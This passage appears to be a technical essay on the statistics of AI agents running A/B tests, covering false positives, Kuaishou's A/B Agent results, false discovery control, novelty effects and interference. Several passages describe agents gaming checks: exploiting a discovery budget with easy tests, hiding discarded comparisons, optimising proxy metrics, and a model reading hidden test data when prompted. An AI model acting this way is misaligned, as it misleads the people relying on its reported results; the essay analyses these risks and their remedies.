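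Running more tests does not by itself change this share, but an agent can change the numbers that go into the formula. If it splits the same users among ten times as many separate tests, an 80% chance of detecting an effect falls to 14%, and at a 10% success rate the false positive risk rises from 22% to 61%. Large platforms avoid much of this by letting each user take part in many experiments at once. The success rate may also fall as the agent uses up the best ideas, or rise if it is better than people at finding them.

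The simplest defence is to test the winners again. A second test with the same power would confirm 64 of the 80 real winners but only about 0.6 of the 22.5 false ones, bringing the risk below 1%. In a comment on the paper, Kohavi writes that Airbnb's search team set its threshold at p = 0.01 and repeated every experiment with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10. A company can also tighten the threshold for the first test. With a 10% success rate, requiring p below about 0.009 cuts the risk to 5%, but keeping 80% power then takes about 50% more users.

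### The winner's curse

The measured effects of real winners also tend to be too large, because a result is more likely to reach significance when chance has inflated it. This is called the winner's curse. In the checkout test, a page with a true lift of 1% reaches significance only about 11% of the time, and its average measured lift in those cases is 3.3%. For a true lift of 3.8%, which the test usually detects, the average significant result is 4.2%, a much smaller exaggeration.

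The errors add up when a company totals its gains. Suppose the agent tests 1,000 ideas with 100,000 users per group, and 100 of the ideas have a true lift of 1%. It will declare about 34 winners, two thirds of them false. The winners' measured lift will average 3.2%, but their true lift will average 0.3%. If the 100 working ideas had a true lift of 3.8% instead, the winners' measured lift would average 4.0% and their true lift 2.9%. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with several treatments, cites work by Lee and Shen on how to correct such totals.

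The gains from a long series of experiments can be modest. At Airbnb, 250 experiments by the search team over a year and a half raised conversion by 6% in total, and the average successful experiment added 0.3%, according to Kohavi and colleagues' power-analysis paper.

A company should correct an inflated estimate if it wants to forecast sales. If it only wants to choose between two new pages, it can launch the one with the higher measured result, because a correction does not help it choose. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the gap between the winner's measured and true performance from the gap between the winner's measured performance and the true performance of the best version. The difference between these two gaps is the regret, which is what the company loses by launching the wrong version.

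No correction worked best in all the simulations. When the versions performed about equally, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates of the winner's performance. This method picks the winner on one part of the data, measures it on the rest, then swaps the parts and averages the results. When one version was much better than the others, the uncorrected estimate did best. Corrections also add noise, so a company that uses one may be unable to tell whether the winner beats its current version.

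### How Kuaishou's A/B Agent learns from its tests

An agent that learns from its own winning tests uses these exaggerated results to design the next one. The A/B Agent at Kuaishou is the clearest published example. It runs on the language model GLM-5.1 and splits each record of a past experiment into short entries that give the reason for a change, how it works, its settings, where it applies, its results and its risks. It files the entries in an "experience tree" by business area, part of the app, stage of the recommendation system and objective.

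When someone gives the agent a new objective, it retrieves entries with similar wording or meaning, favouring those from nearby branches. It then writes a strategy, which is a change to the recommendations with specific settings. Five judging agents score the candidate strategies, and the feasible one with the best overall score goes into a live test. Jiang and colleagues write that human experts step in only to stop system-level risks and do not intervene in judgments about benefit.

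After each round, the agent scores the tested strategy with a utility formula:

U = Σ w_j ρ_j Δ_j − λ Σ w_k max(0, −ρ_k Δ_k)

The first sum runs over the core metrics, such as sales, and the second over the guardrail metrics. Δ is the measured change in a metric, w is the metric's importance, and λ sets how heavily harm counts. ρ is a confidence weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks noisy results towards zero. Jiang and colleagues do not say how the agent calculates it. ρ also shrinks harm, so if a guardrail metric falls by 1.2% and ρ is 0.3, the formula counts a fall of only 0.36%.

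The agent then compares the strategy with the version it came from and with other variants. It tunes the settings of promising strategies, and returns to the experience tree for a different idea when progress stalls or a guardrail metric falls too far. It adds both successes and failures to the tree.

### Five strategies in eight days

Jiang and colleagues report five rounds of tests on Kuaishou's short-video shopping recommendations. Each test used 10% of live traffic, with a control group of the same size. The main metric was gross merchandise value (GMV), the total value of goods sold. For comparison, human experts tuned their own strategy over 10 rounds.

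| Strategy | Tuning time | Change in GMV | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 day | +1.12% | −3.38 to 5.62 |
| Agent 2 | 1 day | +2.57% | 0.20 to 4.93 |
| Agent 3 | 2 days | +2.90% | 0.38 to 5.43 |
| Agent 4 | 2 days | +3.25% | 1.41 to 5.10 |
| Agent 5 | 2 days | +4.83% | 2.38 to 7.27 |
| Experts' final | 14 days | +2.68% | −0.22 to 5.58 |

The fifth strategy's gain over its control group is strong evidence of a real effect. If the reported intervals are 95% intervals, as is usual, the gain's standard error is 1.25 percentage points and the gain is 3.9 standard errors from zero, which gives p ≈ 0.00011. The paper reports nine metrics for each of the five strategies, so a cautious reader might correct for 45 comparisons. This p-value is well below the resulting Bonferroni threshold of 0.05 / 45 ≈ 0.0011, and the fourth strategy's gain in GMV is also below it (p ≈ 0.00055).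 The correction assumes that the tests were otherwise sound and that the agent made no unreported comparisons.

The agent's lead of 2.15 percentage points over the experts is much less certain. If the two tests are independent, the lead has a standard error of √(1.25² + 1.48²), or about 1.94 points, and a 95% interval from −1.6 to 5.9 points. The experts' strategy may be equally good or better. Testing the two strategies against each other would give a more precise answer.

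It is also unclear whether the agent improved from round to round. The five intervals overlap enough that all five strategies could have had the same true effect of about 3.2% (the test for differences gives p = 0.58, again assuming independence). The results do rise every time, which is some evidence of progress, because five equally good strategies tested with equal precision would come out in ascending order only about once in 120 attempts. But a line fitted to the results, weighted by their precision, has a slope only 1.6 standard errors above zero.

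The true effect of the fifth strategy is probably below the measured 4.8%. If five strategies are equally good and each test has a standard error of 1.25 points, the best result will overstate the truth by about 1.45 points on average. Lifts in online experiments also rarely exceed 2% or 3%. If true lifts followed a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1%, combining that assumption with the measured 4.8% would give an estimate of about 1.9%. That estimate could be too low, because Kuaishou's shopping recommendations may have had more room for improvement than most products. Kohavi and colleagues recommend repeating experiments that give surprising results, citing Twyman's law, which holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong.

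Jiang and colleagues also write that the fifth strategy achieved "positive gains across all guardrail metrics". The estimates are positive, but every interval includes zero:

| Guardrail metric | Fifth strategy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.08% | −0.08 to 0.23 |
| Sales in live streams | +0.81% | −0.43 to 2.05 |
| GMV across the platform | +0.19% | −0.38 to 0.76 |
| Orders across the platform | +0.29% | −0.01 to 0.59 |

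The same is true of all 20 guardrail results for the agent's five strategies. Noise may explain both the apparent harm from the first two strategies and its apparent repair by the later ones. The platform-wide figures matter because short videos could gain sales at the expense of other parts of the app. It is unclear from the data whether this happened.

The evidence does support a narrower but still impressive claim. In eight days, with little human involvement, the agent very probably found at least one strategy that raised GMV from short-video recommendations during the test, with no clear damage to the four guardrail metrics. The estimated gain was at least comparable to what the experts achieved in 14 days.

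### What happens when an agent remembers a false winner

An agent with a memory like A/B Agent's may retrieve a false result whenever a similar problem comes up, whereas a person who read it may forget or doubt it. Lindon warns that false discoveries in such a loop lead the agent to more hypotheses based on noise.

Suppose the shop's agent tests a "free returns" badge that has no effect, measures a 3% lift by chance, and stores the lesson that reassuring badges raise purchases. It then proposes badges for delivery, payment and customer service. If only 2% of these ideas work, instead of the usual 10%, the false positive risk at 80% power rises from 22% to 60%. After testing 40 more useless badges, the agent has a 64% chance of at least one more "success", which would seem to confirm the lesson. The agent could discover the mistake by reading the 39 or so failures together, so it is useful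 that A/B Agent stores failures. But some recorded failures will be false, especially when power is low. At 20% power, the agent would record four out of five good ideas as not working.

A false lesson can also spread to other parts of a product. In an evaluation on past tasks, about half of A/B Agent's proposals for two parts of the Kuaishou app drew on strategies from elsewhere in the app.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task resembles one in an agent's memory, the agent produces a very similar output. One agent, which answered questions about health records, got 17% right with a fixed set of 100 correct examples. It got 13% right when it also stored all of its own attempts, and 39% when it stored only those that matched the known answer. An experimentation agent cannot filter its memory this way, because it has only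 a noisy estimate of a change's true effect.

An agent may relearn a false lesson after someone deletes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop called error reproduction, in which a wrong rule shapes what the agent does, the agent stores a record of what it did, and it later derives the same wrong rule from that record. In the shop, someone might delete the lesson about badges but leave a dozen badge tests in memory, and the agent could relearn the lesson from their occasional lucky results.

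One proposed remedy is to keep the records of what happened, write fresh guidance from them for each task, and discard the guidance afterwards. With Llama-4-Scout, this method succeeded on 55% of simulated household tasks, compared with 33% for a memory that kept both records and rules. Keeping both did slightly better in only one of the nine combinations of model and task.

A/B Agent's confidence weight, ρ, reduces the influence of noisy results, including large gains. But it does not correct for selection unless it accounts for how many ideas the agent tried and how often ideas work. If the agent set ρ to 1 minus the p-value, every false winner would keep more than 95% of its measured effect, because its p-value is below 0.05. In the earlier series of ideas with a true lift of 1%, the agent should have kept only about 10% of the average winner's measured lift, and in the series with a true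 lift of 3.8%, about 73%. Retesting a winner before storing it as a lesson would help more than a weight based on the first test alone.

### Controlling the false discovery rate as tests arrive

A company can also limit false winners across the whole series by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of declared discoveries that are false, counted as zero when nothing is declared. The classic way to do this, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, requires all the p-values up front, but an agent has to decide on each test before it knows how many more there will be.

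Alpha-investing solves this by treating the significance level as a budget. Each test spends part of the budget, and each discovery earns some back. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, builds a system for AI-run research around one such method, called LORD. It sets the threshold for test t at

α_t = γ_t W₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γ_(t−s) over all earlier discoveries, where s is the number of the test that made each one)

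Here α is the target false discovery rate and W₀ is the starting budget. The weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … are fixed in advance, decrease along the sequence and add up to 1. Sargsyan's first five weights are 0.0535, 0.0116, 0.0099, 0.0082 and 0.0070.

We can apply LORD to the GMV results of A/B Agent's five strategies, with a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.025:

| Test | p-value | LORD threshold | Discovery? |
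|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0.62 | 0.0013 | No |
| Strategy 2 | 0.033 | 0.00029 | No |
| Strategy 3 | 0.024 | 0.00025 | No |
| Strategy 4 | 0.00055 | 0.00021 | No |
| Strategy 5 | 0.00011 | 0.00017 | Yes |

At the ordinary 5% level, four of the five would have counted as discoveries. The discovery on the fifth test adds 0.025 × 0.0535 to the next threshold, raising it to 0.0015. If the sixth test is not a discovery, the threshold for the seventh falls to 0.0004. The company must fix the starting budget before the first test, because the choice can change the outcome. With a starting budget of 0.005, which Sargsyan also uses, the fifth strategy would have missed its threshold.

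### Costs and gaps

LORD gives up a good deal of statistical power. Sargsyan simulated 2,000 tests, 10% of which had a real effect. Testing at a fixed 5% level found 64% of the real effects, but 41% of its discoveries were false. With LORD, only 1.1% of discoveries were false, but it found just 29% of the real effects. By using LORD, the company would avoid about 90 false discoveries but miss about 70 more real effects. That may be a bad trade for cheap, reversible changes to a website.

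The thresholds also become very strict during a long run of failures. With the starting budget of 0.025, after 99 failures the hundredth test would need a p-value of about 0.00001, and the shop would need 3.5 times as many users as usual for 80% power. Unless the test includes those extra users, the winner's curse will inflate the few results that pass such a threshold more than usual.

Dependence between tests is another problem. LORD's guarantee assumes that the p-values of useless changes are independent of the other p-values, and *e-GAI* (2025) notes that real data rarely meet the conditions such methods need. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) points out that A/B tests may share users and run over the same holidays. Reassigning users for each test removes much of this dependence. Testing several versions against one control group reintroduces it, because a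 control group that happens to perform poorly makes all of them look good.

Xu and Ramdas's method, e-LOND, works under any dependence. It uses e-values, the betting scores behind anytime-valid tests, and declares a discovery at test t if the e-value reaches 1/α_t, where

α_t = α γ_t × (discoveries so far + 1)

To prove the bound, suppose a useless change becomes a discovery. Then its e-value times α_t is at least 1, and the total number of discoveries is at least the number before it plus 1. The change therefore adds at most αγ_t times its e-value to the false share. The e-value of a useless change averages at most 1, and the weights γ_t add up to at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α. The tests don't need to be independent, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages either way.

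This protection makes discoveries even harder. With the same weights, A/B Agent's fifth strategy would need an e-value of about 2,900, but the mixture test from the discussion of peeking could give it at most about 280, even with the most favourable setting. In Xu and Ramdas's simulations, however, e-LOND found more real effects than the standard p-value method that allows any dependence.

An agent may also exploit the budget by repeatedly testing changes that it already knows will work, because each easy discovery earns budget that it can spend on doubtful ideas. If it makes nineteen of these discoveries and one false one, only 5% of its discoveries are false. So the company should decide which tests can earn budget, and exclude repeats of settled questions.

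False discovery control also cannot correct an invalid p-value. In one of Sargsyan's case studies, a flawed test treated overlapping data as independent and produced three p-values below 0.0001, and all three passed LORD. A valid test on separate data gave p-values between 0.125 and 1 for the same three ideas. Peeking or metric shopping in an individual A/B test would make LORD unreliable in the same way.

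The agent's choice of hypotheses also needs some care, because it depends on earlier results. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes DISCO, an agent that looks for patterns in the behaviour of AI models. The part that chooses the next hypothesis starts each round with an empty conversation history. In one version it sees only a coarse table of past results, which helps meet the assumptions behind the method's guarantee. An experimentation agent could work this way, but it would lose details that might help it propose better changes.

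The hardest problem to fix is that an agent can leave tests out of the series. If the agent runs ten comparisons and submits only the one with the smallest p-value, a useless change has nearly ten times the intended chance of passing a strict threshold. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that a typical system keeps no record of the comparisons an agent discards without reporting.

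Sargsyan's software updates the budget automatically whenever the agent tests a hypothesis through it, so the agent cannot skip the update. Sargsyan also tested whether instructions alone would keep an agent away from hidden test data. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tried to read the hidden file. When a prompt rewarded the model only for accuracy and told it to load any test data it could find, every working program it wrote read the file. When the operating system removed the file from the program's environment, no program could read it.

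An experiment platform can apply the same principle by adding each test to the series when it assigns the first user, before the agent has any result to hide. This covers every live test on the platform, but not the comparisons an agent later makes among metrics and user groups, unless the agent must also go through the platform to get those figures.

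## Novelty effects and tests that end too soon

An agent can launch a change whose gain was real during the test but gone a month later, even on a platform that records every test from its first user, which can stop the agent from hiding its failures. In a novelty effect, users respond to a change because it is new, and the response fades as they get used to it. In the opposite case, the primacy effect, users need time to adapt, so a good change looks weak or harmful at first and improves later.

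*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) notes that when a website rearranges its navigation, experienced users may be slower until they learn the new layout. It also describes a novelty effect at Microsoft. When the MSN home page began opening the Hotmail link in a new tab, surprised users probably tried the link several times. The effect shrank but stayed positive, and Microsoft kept the change. A novelty effect can therefore exaggerate a real improvement as well as make a useless change look like an improvement.

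### A gain that halves every five days

Suppose the shop adds a "picked for you" panel to its app, which the same regular customers open every day. The panel raises purchases by 4% at first, but the effect halves every five days and ends at zero. The average effect over the first T days is

4% × (1 − 2^(−T/5)) / (T × ln 2 / 5)

The shop also has a better search box, which raises purchases by a steady 1%.

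| Days measured | Panel | Search box |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | +3.5% | +1% |
| 1–14 | +1.8% | +1% |
| 8–14 only | +0.97% | +1% |
| 15–28 only | +0.25% | +1% |
| 1–28 | +1.0% | +1% |

An agent that tests for two days will choose the panel, and so will one that averages all the days of a two-week test. The search box does slightly better in the second week, but its running average does not catch up with the panel's until day 28.

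The panel does raise purchases by 3.5% over two days, but the agent is wrong to forecast that the gain will last. Bonferroni corrections, LORD and anytime-valid tests would not catch this error, because they guard against mistaking noise for an effect. More users would only narrow the interval around 3.5%. A repeat of the test would also miss the error if it were just as short and used customers who had never seen the panel.

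Stopping a test as soon as its result is significant makes the problem worse, because a novelty effect is largest at the start. According to *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024), many firms call an experiment "long-run" once it reaches significance, whether or not consumers' behaviour has settled.

### What else makes an effect seem to fade

Most suspected novelty and primacy effects at Microsoft turned out to be noise. In a 21-day test of a change that does nothing, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of final results, because it uses only a twenty-first of the data. As users accumulate, the estimate drifts towards zero, and the drift looks smooth because each point on the usual chart includes all the earlier days. Kohavi and colleagues show one such chart from an A/A test. An apparent negative effect improved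 for four days and seemed likely to turn positive by the sixth, but the line later settled around zero.

An agent that picks variants for their strong first days will see most of their measured effects shrink later, even if users respond the same way every day. This is the winner's curse again, so the decline alone is not evidence of a novelty effect.

Weekly cycles can also look like novelty effects. If a change works best at weekends and its test starts on a Saturday, the effect will drop on Monday. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes an algorithm that searches daily results for fading effects but cannot distinguish novelty from other causes of the same trend. Running tests for whole weeks and comparing each day with the same day in other weeks removes most of this confusion.

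The mix of users changes too. If the panel test enrolls the same number of new customers each day, and they all keep returning, the average effect on day 14 is still 1.8%, even though the effect on customers from the first day has fallen to 0.6%. The newer customers raise the average and hide the decline, which analysts can reveal by grouping results by days since each user's first exposure.

That analysis has a flaw too, because users with five days of exposure are probably the most loyal ones, as Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Novelty and Primacy*. If loyal users always respond by 1% and occasional users by 4%, the average response will fall as occasional users drop out, even though nobody's response has changed.

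### Measuring what users learn

Google needed to separate such changes in the sample from changes in the users. People who see poor adverts learn to ignore adverts, an effect Google calls ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to measure this learning.

The first method gives both groups the same version for a period after the experiment. Any difference that remains must come from what the users experienced earlier. But the company learns nothing about long-term effects until the treatment ends, perhaps months later.

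The second gives an answer while the experiment runs:

1. One group of browser cookies gets the new version every day.
2. Each day, Google also draws a fresh random group from a large pool that normally gets the old version, and shows it the new version for that day only.
3. Google compares the two groups on the same day. Both see the same adverts, so a difference in clicks shows what long exposure has taught the first group.

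Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, users' willingness to click approached a new stable level along a roughly exponential curve. Partly because of these studies, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, with good results for users and revenue. A short test might have supported showing more adverts.

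Microsoft's method needs no extra groups. Sadeghi and colleagues estimate learning by period t as

(T_t − T_1) − (C_t − C_1)

where T and C are the averages for the treatment and control groups in each period. For the shop's panel, the effect is 2.6% in the first week and 1.0% in the second, so the estimate is −1.6 percentage points.

They applied the method to an experiment on msn.com that replaced the button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the page rose by 4.7% and clicks on the button by 28%, which an agent rewarded for clicks would have recorded as a success. But the increase in button clicks shrank rapidly from day to day, and the test for a novelty effect in total clicks gave p = 0.0083. The researchers believe that people kept clicking because they expected the button to open Outlook.com. Microsoft stopped the experiment partway to avoid annoying them.

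A fading effect need not involve learning. In a second example, a Microsoft app showed about 300,000 users a special page the first time they opened it after an update, while a similar control group got the regular page. Views of the regular page were 5.07% lower in the treatment group in the first three days, but only 1.23% lower by the third week (p = 0.163). Later launches were identical for both groups, so the effect may have faded because the treatment was over. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that there was no long-term impact, which is too strong because the p-value implies a 95% interval from about −3.0% to +0.5%.

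Microsoft's design compares different days, so a seasonal change in the effect can look like learning. Google's avoids this by comparing both groups on the same day, but it is less precise when users are scarce. In a 14-day simulation with a true decay rate of 0.333, Microsoft's method gave an estimate of 0.339 with a standard error of 0.052. The tested version of Google's design split the same users into 14 groups and gave 0.581 with a standard error of 2.107, which is too noisy to be useful.

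Both methods can miss harm if they count only active users. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, simulated a streaming service that inserts adverts between streams. In the first week, advert clicks rose by 0.32 on average. The estimated long-term effect among active users was only 0.02. But total clicks expected over users' remaining time with the service fell by 0.70 because annoyed users left, and the average for active users no longer counted them.

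The researchers' estimator combines users who joined on different days. Its intervals were about half as wide as those from Google's comparison and a third as wide as those from Microsoft's, which used only the users present from the start. The simulated effects followed the exponential shape that the estimator assumes, so it may perform worse on real data.

### How often a short test picks the wrong change

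Effects often change in size over time but seldom reverse direction. In 2012, Kohavi and colleagues found no Microsoft experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. *Evaluating for the long term*, which grew out of a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, reports broad agreement that reversals are rare. The experts also agreed that novelty effects are common, but disagreed about how often novelty effects change a decision. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, the gain in daily users later shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

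The exceptions include changes to content quality. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, had recovered after three months, and then rose above that of a comparison group. Conversely, Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, the most important of which dealt with clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month those users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active.

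These results should reassure a company whose changes resemble past ones. They are less reassuring when an agent searches for large early effects, because the changes it picks will include more exceptions than an ordinary set of tests does.

### An agent that never sees the gain fade

Suppose the agent tests five panel designs in a row on the same customers, for two days each, against a control group that keeps the old app. If every design feels as new as the first, each round shows a gain of 3.5%, and the improvement seems to last all ten days. With a single design left in place, the gain would have fallen to 1% by then. If the agent compounded the five wins, it would report a total lift of 19%, although none of the designs has any lasting value. The gain would disappear soon after the agent stopped making changes, or earlier if customers grew tired of them.

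The agent could not discover this from its own records, which would contain only the first two days of each design. The rounds of Kuaishou's A/B Agent lasted one or two days, and Jiang and colleagues report no later measurement of the winning strategies. The strategies' gains may well have lasted, because users notice a new ranking less than a new button. But the 2018 paper on biased experiments lists three types of change as most prone to novelty effects: large redesigns, notifications or badges, and recommendation algorithms with few candidates to show. Such algorithms are presumably prone to them because users soon exhaust the fresh suggestions.

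Fast iteration also discards changes whose benefits take time to appear. A new menu might lower purchases by 1% at first, with its effect then climbing towards +2% and closing half the remaining gap every five days. Its average effect would be −0.6% over the first two days but +0.7% over the first two weeks. YouTube's Online Agent, which re-ranks its candidates daily, could drop such a change before its delayed metrics arrived.

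In most of these cases the agent would be inheriting an error from people, who also run short tests. The 2018 paper found that experimenters were mostly unaware of the novelty effects in their own experiments. An agent that always tests for two days makes the same mistake whether the result is good or bad. Its selection rule then favours novelty, even though the agent doesn't intend it to.

If the agent accepted early gains at once but extended tests that began badly, on the grounds that users needed time to adapt, that would be biased search. Kohavi and colleagues saw people at Microsoft reason this way about features they had helped to build. Deliberate exploitation would require the agent to recognise that its score depends only on the first days and to choose changes for that reason. The company could test for this by telling one copy of the agent that it will be scored on day 2 and another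 that it will be scored on day 60, then seeing whether only the first keeps proposing badges and redesigns. That result would still not show bad faith, since the company may have told the agent that early gains are the goal.

### Making the agent wait

The simplest remedy is a minimum duration that the agent cannot change. In *AgentX*, the platform's configuration sets a minimum and maximum number of days for each test. The monitoring agent's prompt tells it to check whether a test has reached the minimum and forbids it from altering the experiment. *RecSys Factory* (2026), which describes agents for three lines of business, leaves novelty effects to each team's own testing system, outside the agent platform.

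A two-week minimum covers the weekly cycle but may be far too short for other effects. Participants in the industry workshop said that when social media platforms change their ranking, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it would have reached only 28% of that size by the last day of a two-week test. In an advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

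Running an experiment longer does not always make the estimate more precise. At Bing, the confidence interval for the percentage change in sessions per user barely narrowed as an experiment continued, because the number of sessions varied more between users as the sample grew. Including more users per day would help, but would leave fewer for other tests.

When an effect is still changing, the usual advice is to run the test longer. This conflicts with the safeguard against peeking. Daley and colleagues explain that Meta now audits its ABTest Agent's sessions for proposals to extend an experiment after seeing the results. The company can follow both rules if, before the test starts, it writes into the plan the condition for an extension and which period's data it will use to decide. The statistical test must also account for the extension.

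Google's comparison of long-exposed and newly exposed users works only if the treatment stays in place. An agent that replaces its design every two days never produces a long-exposed group. Its earlier tests can also affect the results of later ones. The effect of one 47-day experiment at Bing persisted in the same users for about three weeks after it ended, and users who had encountered a serious bug had not fully recovered after three months. Reassigning users for each test spreads these after-effects evenly across the new groups but does not remove them.

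### Short-term substitutes for long-term outcomes

If the agent cannot wait, the company can give it a short-term substitute for the long-term outcome. The simplest substitute is the early effect on that same outcome, which the workshop experts found hard to improve on. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes a more elaborate one that Google built for adverts, which predicts ads blindness from the relevance of the adverts and the quality of the pages they lead to. Each data point for the model required a study of about three months, so Google had very few, and it found changes to the user interface much harder to model.

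A poorly chosen substitute metric can improve when users are worse off. When a bug made Bing show very poor search results, queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend judging search experiments mainly by sessions per user, since satisfied people come back more often.

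Even a substitute metric that predicted well in the past can stop predicting well once an agent optimises it. Suppose past tests show that changes which bring users back on day 7 also keep them active on day 60. An agent could send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity would rise, but for a reason that has little to do with why it used to predict day-60 activity. A workshop participant called this "metric gaming". An agent could do it by accident, by trying many changes and keeping whichever ones raised day-7 activity.

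Learning a substitute from logs of ordinary behaviour adds another problem, because people with more free time are more active both now and later. Past experiments are a better basis, but a treatment group that by chance contains more active users will look good on both the early metric and the late one. As a result, the two metrics will appear closely related across experiments even if analysts reshuffle the treatment labels so that no real effects exist. Analysts can remove this false link by splitting each experiment's users at random and taking the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

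*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes to predict a new experiment's long-term effect from its early data and a large store of completed experiments. Automated search can also target long-term outcomes directly, as Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025) do at Meta in *Experimenting, Fast and Slow*. But an archive of two-day tests contains no long-term outcomes to learn from. A company whose agent runs such short tests therefore has to leave some of the agent's changes running untouched for months, including some that looked mediocre at first, or keep a holdback group of users on the old version.

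## Interference: when the treatment changes the control group

A company can test a change for months and still measure its effect wrongly, because the control group may not show what would have happened without the change. Every calculation so far assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users get. Interference occurs when that assumption fails.

To write the assumption down, let w₁, …, wₙ be the assignments of all n users, with 1 for treatment and 0 for control. In principle, user i's outcome Yᵢ could depend on the whole list. The assumption is that it depends only on the user's own entry:

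Yᵢ(w₁, …, wₙ) = Yᵢ(wᵢ)

Statisticians call this the no-interference part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). The company wants to know the total effect, the average of Yᵢ(1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, …, 0), which compares a world where everyone has the new version with one where nobody does. A test shows only a mixture of the two, so the company needs the assumption to treat its groups as samples of those two worlds. Wang, in *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*, describes the assumption as the usual basis for extrapolating from eBay's tests to all customers.

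### A discount that adds no rides

Suppose a ride-hailing company can supply 800 rides an evening and already sells all of them, 400 to each half of its riders. It gives a discount to one half. Those riders now book 440 rides, which leaves 360 for the other half. The test shows a gain of 22%, since 440 / 360 = 1.22. If the company gives everyone the discount, it still supplies 800 rides and earns less for each.

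The random assignment and the statistics are both sound. More evenings of data would only narrow the interval around 22%. Retesting winners removes most false discoveries, but it would not help here because a second test would confirm the result.

A smaller test would not help either. Suppose only 1% of riders get the discount, and they are still 22% more successful at getting a car. The control group loses about 0.2% of its rides, too little to notice, but the measured gain is the same. So a company cannot rule out interference by checking that the control group's figures held steady.

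### Shared stock and shared budgets

Airbnb measured this bias in March 2019 by testing the same change under two designs at once, across 2.6 million listings (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*). Treated listings had a higher guest fee than control listings. A guest put off by the fee might book a control listing nearby instead. The test would then record one booking lost in the treatment group and one gained in the control group, although Airbnb had lost no bookings overall.

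The researchers grouped the listings into clusters that tend to attract the same guests. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned each listing's fee separately. In the rest, they gave all the listings in a cluster the same fee. The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings per listing by 0.345 under separate assignment and 0.277 under cluster assignment. They multiplied the published figures by a secret constant, so only the ratio is meaningful. Interference therefore made up at least 20% of the estimate from separate assignment, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 29%. The true share is probably higher, because some guests still compare listings in different clusters.

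A company that believed the larger figure would overestimate how sensitive guests are to fees. Holtz and colleagues also cite earlier marketplace research, including Blake and Coey's work on eBay, in which ordinary tests overstated effects by up to 100%.

Advertising budgets cause the same problem. Liu, Mao and Kang (2020), in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, give the example of an advertiser that already spends its whole $100 budget. A better algorithm for choosing who sees the advert cannot raise that spending. But in a test, the treatment group gets more of the $100 and the control group gets less, so the algorithm seems to raise revenue. On LinkedIn, where the researchers worked, ignoring interference "typically results in one to two times overestimation of the treatment effect". *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on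 Auction Experiments* (2016) calls such interference unavoidable when some advertisers in an auction are in treatment and others in control.

### Social networks can hide harm

Interference can also make an effect look too small. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of a new reply box for Facebook Stories. The old box let viewers scroll through a row of emojis, and the new one hid the emojis behind a single button. Viewers sent about 24% fewer emoji replies and 12% more text replies. Earlier tests had found no effect on the people who create stories, because each creator received replies from viewers in both groups.

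Facebook then ran an ordinary test alongside one that assigned whole clusters of people who interact through Stories. The share of creators who got any feedback fell by 0.91% in the cluster test and by 0.05% in the ordinary one. An agent that saw only the ordinary test could have reported that creators were practically unaffected.

Another Facebook test in the same paper had the opposite bias. The company moved job adverts with few applications higher up the page and counted applications to jobs that had not yet received any. When a treated user applied to such a job, the next application from a control user no longer counted. The ordinary test, which assigned individual users, showed a gain of 71.8%, and a test that assigned whole commuting areas showed 49.7%.

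### Models that learn from both groups

Two recommendation algorithms in a test often keep learning from the same logs. Suppose the treatment algorithm shows people new videos that nobody has rated yet. Its users sit through the bad ones, while the control algorithm learns from the logs which ones are good and recommends only those. The test then understates the benefit of trying new videos.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this interference in a test that boosted recent content in some countries. Control countries whose viewing overlapped more with that of treated countries also engaged more with the boosted content. Training each algorithm only on its own group's data would stop the leak, but it would leave both algorithms with less data, which might hurt one more than the other. *Choosing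 the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) says that fully isolating the groups is often infeasible.

This matters for a system such as YouTube's, where an agent runs several candidate ranking models at once. If the candidates share their logs, the agent will tend to favour models that do well on data collected by the other candidates. After launch, such a model has to find good videos without that data.

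### Adverts shown to different kinds of people

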